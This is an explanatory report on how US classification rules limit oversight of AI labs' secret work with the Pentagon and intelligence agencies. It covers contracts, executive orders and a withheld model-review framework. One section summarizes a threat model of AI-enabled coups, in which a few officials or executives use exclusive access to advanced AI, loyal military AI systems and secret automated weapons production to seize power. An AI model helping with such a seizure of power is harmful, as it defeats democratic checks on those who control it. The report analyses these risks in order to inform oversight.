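# National-Security Classification and the Oversight of Partnerships Between AI Labs and Government

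## What is classified work, and which checks can it weaken?

Classified work uses or produces information that the United States government has formally decided to keep secret because its release could damage national security. For decades, soldiers, spies, weapons laboratories and defense contractors did most of it. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now do it too. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

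Secrecy law determines who may know about many lab–government partnerships, in which a lab builds, adapts, tests or runs models for or with the government. Directors, employees, legislators, judges and reporters all restrain powerful organizations by finding out what they are doing. Classification can prevent this, sometimes for very good reasons.

### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

Congress has legislated on parts of classification policy, but presidents have more regularly set it by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The main text is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sorts classified information into three levels by the harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak. The levels are Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for "serious" damage,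 and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which one applies.

Anyone who summarizes or extracts classified material must carry its markings into the new document. A lab engineer who writes up test results from Secret data has therefore written a Secret report, even though she has no authority to classify anything herself.

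To read that report, a person needs an official finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need-to-know. People usually call the eligibility finding a clearance, though the more exact term is personnel clearance. A company needs a separate facility clearance before it can hold classified contracts. The U.S. Code (2014) requires the president to set access procedures that bind every department.

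Need-to-know limits access more than newcomers expect. A Top Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to browse Top Secret files. The Obama administration's order defines need-to-know as a determination within the executive branch that a person requires specific classified information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function." So the officials under scrutiny, or their colleagues, often decide who may see the information. Because the purpose must also be governmental, someone whose job is to protect shareholders or inform readers has to show that the government's own work requires them to have it.

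Some material carries restrictions in addition to its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified information that draws on intelligence sources, methods or analysis. Officials divide it into compartments, and a person must be formally admitted to each one. SCI is not a fourth level above Top Secret, although people often describe it as one. Special access programs place similar restrictions on other unusually sensitive projects, each with its own access list.

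### Secure rooms and networks

People read and discuss SCI in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which is a room or building that officials have accredited as secure against eavesdropping and intrusion. People must leave their phones outside. Classified data moves over networks separate from the public internet. SIPRNet is the Pentagon's main network for Secret information, and JWICS carries Top Secret information and SCI.

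The Pentagon grades cloud computing systems by Impact Level, a number that rises with the sensitivity of the data. Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Impact Level 7 is the customary name for environments that hold Top Secret information.

Putting a model on such a network changes who can monitor its use. Ordinary customers' requests often pass through computers that the lab controls, so the lab can look for misuse. On a classified network, only cleared people with a need to know may read the requests and answers. If the agency runs the system itself, those people may not include anyone at the lab.

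### Classified, confidential or simply withheld

Classification is only one reason outsiders cannot learn about a partnership. Another is commercial confidentiality, which protects a company's own secrets, such as its prices and training methods. It rests on trade-secret law and private agreements. The company can usually waive it, and a court or congressional committee can often override it. An official or company may also simply refuse to answer, either because nobody can force an answer or by claiming a right to silence unrelated to classification.

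One document can call for both classification and commercial confidentiality. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump told officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models." The order also sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to those models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, under confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms that appear mainly to protect the company's property.

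A later order requires contractors to alert the White House when Congress asks them for information and to follow the White House's instructions on what to withhold, or risk losing their contracts, according to FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. The stated basis is executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep confidential executive-branch communications from Congress and the courts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional." If contractors obey it, they could refuse information even to a legislator with every security clearance.

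As a rough test, classification is the obstacle if the person asking for a file could see it once they had a clearance and a need-to-know. If they still could not, the remedy is a subpoena, a contract clause or a disclosure law.

### Who checks a lab, and who checks an agency

| Check | On whom | What it must know in order to act |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The company | They must know what the company has promised the government and what could go wrong, since they answer for its strategy and risks. |
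| Staff | The company | They must know what customers do with the models they build before they can object, resign or report it. |
| Investors | The company | They must know of revenue, liabilities and disputes large enough to change what the company is worth. |
| Regulators | The company | They must know what a model can do and how the company tests and secures it. |
| Congress | The agency | Members must know that a program exists, what it does and what it costs before they can fund, change or forbid it. |
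| Courts | The agency | Judges need a party who can show an injury, and evidence of what the agency did. |
| Inspectors general | The agency | These internal watchdogs need the program's records and access to the people who run it. |
| Press | Both | Reporters need a document, or a person willing and able to talk. |
| Voters | The agency | They must know enough about a result to hold an elected official responsible for it. |

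These checks depend on one another. Voters get most of their information from the press and Congress, reporters learn from staff and documents, and a court cannot act until someone with evidence brings a case. A rule that silences a few dozen engineers can therefore keep information from many people who never signed a nondisclosure agreement.

### What secrecy protects

President Obama's order begins by acknowledging that democracy requires an informed public. It then gives the standard defense of classification, that some information must stay confidential to protect citizens, democratic institutions and dealings with other nations.

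A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. A presidential memo directs agencies to guard frontier models and the data centers that power them from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. A commercial model's weights are normally company property and not classified information. An agency that has tuned a model on secret intelligence has a stronger case for classifying the result, because models can reproduce pieces of their training data.

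An exploit, a way of breaking into software through a flaw, stops working once the software's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it. Publishing which attacks a given model can carry out would also help a hostile intelligence service choose which model to steal. Human sources can be killed if they are exposed. Foreign governments share intelligence on the understanding that it stays private, and the order presumes that leaking it causes damage.

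Military plans raise a problem specific to AI systems, because an officer who asks a model to compare supply routes includes part of the plan in the request. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified items, such as routine usage logs, if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification.

After President Trump said that one of his officials could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official warned that careless declassification could ruin cyber exploits, endanger foreign relationships and cause deaths (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*).

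These are strong reasons to keep secrets from adversaries, but weaker reasons to keep them from legislators and inspectors. Overseers seldom need to know the exploit or the supply route, and can often do their jobs with the program's cost, legal basis and error rate. Defenders of tight secrecy reply that each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, which can't be undone.

The strength of that reply depends partly on how well officials classify information. In an October 2026 memo reported by ExecutiveGov, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, complained that outdated procedures produce incorrect classifications and trap vital data. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper argues that overclassification deprives lawmakers and the public of insight into whether the government acts lawfully and spends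 money responsibly.

### The double black box

The law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI makes national security decisions even harder to oversee. In her Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, which previews her book of the same name, she writes that classification already hides these decisions, Congress lacks staff and expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. AI adds to the problem because users and even programmers generally cannot see how a system reached its recommendation. When a secret program uses such a system, even the insiders who make a decision cannot fully explain it.

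Her book describes how particular overseers become less able to do their jobs, as Patel (2025) recounts in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*. Government lawyers, who have to judge whether an operation is legal, will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a private contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether intelligence officers used AI to produce a key report. They may not even know which incidents to investigate.

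Secrecy makes a model's opacity a bigger problem because it can limit who tests the model. Users arguably don't need to understand a model's inner workings if tests show how often it errs, and militaries rely on plenty of things that their users cannot explain. Academics, rival companies and hobbyists can probe a public model and publish its failures. Inside a classified program, however, the agency and its contractor may do all the testing, and both would like the program to succeed. Deeks worries that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even in well-meaning people.

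Besides new duties to report to Congress, Deeks looks to less traditional checks, including technology companies, which have expertise and infrastructure that the government needs. Patel doubts that these companies will restrain anyone. AI companies campaign for wider national security use of their products and warn against regulation, and Deeks grants that they could be careless or untruthful about their training data. A lab can still turn down a contract, which gives it leverage that no congressional staffer has, but it loses revenue by doing so.

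### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

Deeks is mostly concerned with error and drift. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are concerned with deliberate abuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that a few executives or officials with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to seize power, even in an established democracy. That strand of their argument has roughly five premises:

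1. AI comes to surpass top human experts at tasks that help in taking power, such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy.
2. Very few projects can build such systems. Costs keep rising, AI that speeds up AI research widens the leader's advantage, and a government may merge the projects.
3. Within those projects, access shrinks to a handful of people. Dangerous capabilities stay off the market, automation replaces the researchers who now need access, and chief executives or heads of state exempt themselves from the limits on everyone else.
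4. Outsiders do not realize how capable the systems have become, so they do not respond.
5. The group turns its advantage into control by hacking military systems, secretly building weapons, or outmaneuvering its opponents in ordinary politics.

The claims about AI's abilities and the small number of projects depend little on secrecy and mainly on technology and economics. Exclusive access does not strictly require secrecy either, since a president could openly reserve a system for himself. But secrecy makes exclusive access easier to defend, and the authors expect that heads of state and military leaders may be able to demand it on national security grounds.

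Both the outsiders' ignorance and the hidden arms program depend entirely on secrecy. Raising an army today is nearly impossible to conceal because it takes many people and a long time, but in the imagined scenario, automated factories have no workers who might blow the whistle.

An official would rely on classification for secrecy, but commercial confidentiality could be enough for a chief executive. According to an April 2025 paper, no rule then required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

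In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson called it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be enough for a head of state to carry out a coup. He found it easier to imagine a leader filling the armed forces with AI systems loyal to him personally, and thought the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to work out how to get them installed. Ending secrecy would not remove this danger, because a leader could install the systems openly by arguing that military AI should obey the commander in chief.

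The scenario also assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when the authors wrote. Coups in mature democracies are rare, but the authors attribute this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions, and they fear that AI could replace those soldiers. The rarity of past coups is therefore weaker evidence against the scenario than a skeptic might hope. The more modest claim that secrecy can remove the warning other people would need to act in time holds up best.

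Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would also keep military capabilities out of wide circulation. Where publication would endanger national security, they would still give the information to a significant number of the project's employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. They therefore accept much of the case for keeping such work from the public. The remaining dispute is over how many people should see it under safeguards and who gets to choose them.

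## What are AI labs doing for the government in secret, and what is publicly known?

The fullest public record of what frontier AI labs do for the Pentagon comes from more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on those documents. Much of what else is publicly known comes from official announcements and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

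### The 2025 prototype agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for uses including combat, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. According to The Intercept, these prototypes became the basis of the tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

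All four contracts provide for the lab and the Pentagon to share information. The lab may receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, it briefs officials on how its models perform and where it expects the technology to go, and comments on the Pentagon's strategy for frontier AI. Google also agreed to brief officials, in classified and unclassified sessions, on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

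The labs advise the Pentagon on how to adopt a product they sell. They also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. The reason given in the contracts is that the labs know what is coming next and can help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise." This is plausible, since few outsiders see unreleased models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the arrangement is a conflict of interest. She said the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favored risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She would rely on independent assessments instead.

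The Pentagon ordered more from the companies as the project went on. Later versions of the contracts list additional deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### Onto the classified networks

Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks early, as part of Maven, a toolkit from the contractor Palantir that helps military staff choose targets. A lab's model can thus enter secret work inside another company's product. When the Pentagon sought a follow-up agreement with Anthropic for classified networks, the company insisted that the contract ban domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the technology for any lawful purpose. The talks collapsed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which the company challenged in court.

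OpenAI reportedly finalized its own deal on February 27, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "definitely rushed." The amended contract, dated the same day, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers may deploy to "warfighting support settings," which include combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world.

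The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight," but the government redacted all of its text, and the heading alone isn't enough to tell who oversees what. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. That is weak evidence that those companies agreed to less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for the papers that correspond to OpenAI's classified deployment.

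Two other documents indicated that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refuses military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements covering its classified networks with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. It added Oracle a few hours later. The announcement covered Impact Levels 6 and 7, which include the most highly classified systems. Although the Pentagon announced them as agreements, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still working out the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not disclose when the models would become available or what, if anything,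 it would pay.

The companies in the May deals accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had resisted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprinted New York Times report. But OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. Both accounts could be true, for instance if OpenAI and the Pentagon consider those uses unlawful. An outsider would need the unredacted contract to check.

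Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users had taken to newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster.

The public knows little about how the government uses AI models in classified work. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that the U.S. military command responsible for the Middle East used Anthropic's model in the bombardment of Iran, partly to identify targets. The Pentagon has not explained how it used AI to find those targets. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

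Reports that the Pentagon plans to let companies train models on classified data are hard to confirm from this record. The contracts provide for "iterative refinement" of models for work such as intelligence analysis and let labs receive military test datasets. Neither provision requires training on classified data, because engineers can test a model on secret problems and then improve it with unclassified data. The difference matters for secrecy because testing does not change a model's weights, so it cannot store secrets in them.

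### Anthropic and the NSA

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did not end the company's intelligence work. In May 2026 American officials said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to keep using Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model known for finding and exploiting software flaws. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported their explanation that the spy agencies were short of the newest Nvidia chips and Mythos can also run on older ones. Breaking Defense had also mentioned the NSA's use of Mythos, but only as something reported elsewhere, so it may not count as a second confirmation.

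The same officials said Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified contract that would omit the "any lawful use" language and keep the model away from Americans' data. The White House hoped other companies would accept similar terms. The NSA and CIA could agree to such limits more easily than the Pentagon, because the law already restricts what they may collect on Americans. OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA at the time, so the company would need a separate deal. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services declined to comment because the work was classified.

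The public learned some of the terms of a classified contract, including a fairly reassuring one, from people who were not supposed to discuss it. Outsiders cannot confirm that the final text contains the limit on Americans' data. It is also unclear whether Michael's 90% figure includes the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

### The June 2026 order

Government access to models goes beyond contracts for their use. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, which grew out of alarm over what Mythos could do, concerns models that companies have not yet released. Under the order, the NSA's director uses the classified cyber benchmark to designate "covered frontier models," and developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration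 with AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the process. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify. The NSA's director consults other national security officials before deciding, and the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

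The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe the period instead as a wait before public release.

An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government longer access, up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off a signing ceremony for that draft in May, hours before it was due to begin, and told reporters that he "didn't like aspects of" the order.

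Developers formally keep control under the executive order. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, stresses that the order does not require licensing or safety testing and gives the government no veto over a launch. The Commerce Department already had voluntary testing arrangements with several developers, and WilmerHale notes that the order adds classified evaluation by national security agencies.

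Critics answer that the government has enough power over companies to make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) bases this charge on events in the weeks after the order. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

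OpenAI's statement is good evidence that a government request was enough to change a launch. The claim that OpenAI acted out of fear of being treated like Anthropic is an inference, since a company might also hold back a model because it shares the government's worries. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that outsiders can't tell a justified restriction from a favor or a punishment while the standards are secret.

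### The withheld framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

Officials told a handful of tech firms at a briefing that the framework would stay unpublished but that they would hold a public event to promote it, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. A separate account says the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, were largely absent from the preview.

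Semafor reported that firms that had not attended the selective briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, and Stan describes a coalition of left and right that wanted the same. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that two Democratic senators asked about industry influence on the framework. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that a disclosure suit by the group Protect Democracy produced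 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out.

Companies have begun to use the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or reveal who took part. The public knows about the review of OpenAI's Astra model because Altman chose to mention in September that the company had submitted it, calling the experience "productive."

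The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis. The framework appears to have remained unpublished as of early December.

### The case for keeping it private

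An opinion column in Semafor defends the secrecy. The author accepts that secret tests inspire little confidence, and notes that nobody approves medicines or cars that way. But he doubts that the government is concealing a serious safety test, because the science for one does not exist yet and most of the expertise is in private companies. He thinks the framework mainly gives the government early knowledge of what is coming. That could be valuable for cyber attack and defense, which officials would want to keep private anyway.

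A good argument for hiding the benchmark is that if the tests leaked, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile government would learn which attacks American officials fear most. An agency that uses an unreleased model to find a flaw also needs time to repair its own systems before others can find the same flaw.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for the rules around the tests. A hacker gains little from knowing how officials choose trusted partners, how they protect a company's weights, or how a developer can appeal. But those rules affect who gains from early access. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names one political party's national committee a trusted partner shortly before an election, but not the other's. Nothing suggests this has happened. Publishing the selection rules would make it harder and would reveal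 no exploit.

The defense also assumes that the framework does little more than give officials an early look. If they use it to delay launches, as they delayed GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished, companies and the public have a stronger claim to know the standards.

### What is classified, and what is merely unpublished

Officials and companies have kept these matters from the public on quite different grounds.

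| Matter | Why outsiders cannot see it |
|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark | Trump's order requires a classified process. |
| NSA contract with Anthropic | Officials described it as classified while they were finalizing it. |
| Later deliverables in the Pentagon contracts | The government cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it redacted them. |
| Payments and start dates under the May 2026 agreements | The Pentagon left them out of its announcement. |
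| Framework for reviewing models | The White House has withheld it and did not answer Semafor's question about why. |
| Results of reviews and names of participants | Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose them. |

Of these, the framework's classification status is the least clear. It relies on a classified benchmark, so parts of it may be classified too. But an order that calls for a classified benchmark does not automatically classify every rule about how companies volunteer, and none of the press accounts establishes that officials have classified the whole framework. If they have not, the White House could publish most of it without declassifying anything.

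### The federal testing center

While national security agencies built a classified way to test models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small civilian division of the Commerce Department, stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump's instruction to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

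In November 2026, two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The center had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. It also had no permanent leader. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

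Critics told the Associated Press they feared that decisions would be politicized and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the tech industry. Others thought that moving the center closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. The AP's report gives no example of an altered finding and relies on two unnamed sources for the new reporting line. The halt in publication is easier to verify and matters more here, because outsiders could compare the center's reports with the companies' own claims.

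Nothing in the report indicates that officials classified the center's work. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, argues that the administration now presents model safety in general as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, and that this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes the Pentagon's Emil Michael.

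The administration's main public commitment on safety relies on companies to check themselves. On September 29 six of them signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On December 3 the White House announced that the companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and that they aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary and separate from the unpublished framework, and its published terms contain nothing about how the government's own tests work.

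### A forecast from 2025

All of these arrangements leave private companies in charge of building the models. Before the deals and orders of 2026, Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tried to estimate whether the government would eventually take over that role. Their paper, *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy.

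Forecasters and experts estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold, assuming the system was first developed in the United States by 2035. The average of their median estimates was 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the experts. Their average 90% confidence interval was very wide, from 11% to 61%.

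Participants considered a government-led consortium of labs the most likely route, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. They gave a government laboratory and the nationalization of a company 4% each, and legal compulsion 3%. On average, they put the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project at 46%. Multiplying this by the average chance that the government would lead a project gives a roughly 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control.

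The participants drew on a dataset of 35 earlier American innovations and their own judgment. The government had led 78% of the dataset's megaprojects but only 23% of past AI developments, so the answer depended heavily on which precedents seemed most relevant. Participants barely changed their estimates after discussion. The figure reflects what eleven informed people believed in 2025, and they could not have considered the classified-network agreements, the June order or the dispute with Anthropic.

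The full report also defines a project as government-led only if the government both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model to deploy as it sees fit. A law that forced companies to hand over copies of their models would not qualify. Nor would any of the arrangements known from 2025 and 2026, since the labs still decide what to train and when.

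## What may the government classify, and how often is secrecy misused?

Under President Obama's Executive Order 13526, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls, or produces, or that others produce for it. A lab that decides what to train usually owns the resulting model, which limits what the government can classify.

The order still appears to be in force. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) names it as the governing text, and Lauren Harper's September 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats it the same way. The report comes from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a National Archives unit that inspects how agencies handle secrets. National Security Council staff set out to overhaul the rules in June 2022 but had published no new policy by the end of fiscal year 2024.

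### What the order allows and forbids

The order's text, which the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces, sets four conditions for classifying something new. All four must hold:

1. Someone with original classification authority makes the decision. The president, the vice president and designated agency heads have this authority and can delegate it in writing to other officials.
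2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories. Those closest to AI are military plans and weapons, intelligence methods and cryptology, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems.
4. The official finds that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

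A model that can break into computer networks would meet the third and fourth conditions fairly easily, so the second condition does the most to keep a lab's own work unclassified.

Under the order, an official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified, but this rule creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security.

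Section 1.7 bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. The ban concerns motive, so an official may still classify an embarrassing document if its release would harm national security. Anyone who alleges a violation has to show why the official classified the information.

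### Who decides, and for how long

Agencies reported 1,661 grants of original classification authority in fiscal year 2024. The figure for 2011 was 2,362, then the lowest on record, according to *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012), a summary by the library news site infoDOCKET.

These officials make only a tiny share of classification decisions. The rest are derivative, meaning that people must carry over the markings from their sources. Agencies reported 53,425 original decisions in fiscal year 2015, according to infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016), and 58,501 in 2017. Harper notes that they also reported 49 million derivative decisions in 2017, more than 800 for every original one. ISOO has not published a government-wide count since then, because the agencies' data were too poor.

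Officials record their original classification decisions in guides that everyone else must follow. One overcautious line in a guide can therefore lead people who follow the rules to classify thousands of documents needlessly. AI may add to the number of classified documents, because an analyst can have a model summarize Secret reports all day, and each summary needs a derivative marking.

An official who classifies information must set a date or event for its declassification. The default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Some information, such as key weapons designs and the identities of human sources, can stay classified longer. Under the default, a classified evaluation of a 2026 model could stay secret until 2036, long after the model is obsolete. In exceptional cases, an agency can release information that still meets the standard for classification if the public interest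 in it outweighs the harm from disclosure.

Under the order, people who lawfully hold classified information, including a lab's cleared engineers, can challenge its classification status and are expected to do so if they think it is wrong. Agencies must protect them from retribution and offer an impartial review. Challengers can then appeal to an interagency panel. The panel received one such appeal in fiscal year 2024, from someone at the NSA. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified.

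Anyone else can ask an agency to review a document for declassification, and can eventually appeal to the same panel. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 of these appeals, covering 33 documents, and released 26 of the documents in whole or in part. People choose which documents to appeal, and some of these dated from 1961, so the figures do not show that officials were wrong to classify those 26 in the first place. About 1,200 appeals were waiting. At that year's pace, the panel would need roughly 50 years to clear them, counting new appeals and those that staff closed without a decision.

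### Can the government make a lab's own research secret?

A contract is the most direct way for a lab's work to come under the classification rules. Work that a lab does for an agency counts as produced for the government, and the agency tells the lab which parts are classified. If the lab's staff create something they think should be classified, they must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

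The federal operating manual for contractors with classified work allows the government to classify a contractor's independent research only if the research incorporates classified information that the contractor had received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. So an agency could classify the weights of a model that a lab had tuned on classified intelligence. The lab's original model would remain unclassified, even if a copy ran on a Top Secret network.

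The government does not appear to "control" that copy in the sense required to satisfy the ownership condition. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and a lab's commercial weights did not originate with an agency.

Training methods could cause more trouble in practice. Suppose an engineer on a classified contract discovers a better way to train models for long planning tasks. If the method came from secret data or the contract paid for it, the agency may be able to classify it, and the lab could not use it in its commercial products. A lab therefore has good reason to agree with the agency, before signing, on when such methods can be classified.

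The government can also classify what it learns from testing a model. When the NSA runs its cyber benchmark on an unreleased model, the results are the government's own information, even though the model is not. Running the test does not give officials any power to classify the model itself.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventions regardless of who owns them. If the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), a research group. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it.

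At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new ones that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. The Navy sponsored 168 and the Air Force 113. A speaker in the patent-practice video *Your patent sucks* puts the fiscal year 2025 total at 6,543, which is plausible but weaker evidence than the office's own table.

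Most of these orders cover work that the government supported, so the figures do not show that it has silenced thousands of private inventors. The government calls orders on inventors without such support "John Doe" orders, and issued 25 in fiscal year 2023 and none in 2024. In discussing the 2013 figures, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that these orders might violate the First Amendment because they forbid speech in advance, but it knew of no inventor who had sued on that ground. Not every order concerns classified information. Of the Defense Department's 350 new orders in 2024, 145 were of a type for export-controlled technology and 94 were of a type for classified material.

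The act matters less to AI labs than its breadth suggests, because it applies to patent applications. A lab that keeps its training method as a trade secret files no application, so the patent office has nothing to restrict. If the lab does apply, a secrecy order could stop it from publishing a paper on the same method. The act is even less likely to cover a model's weights, since an application describes how an invention works and would not normally include them.

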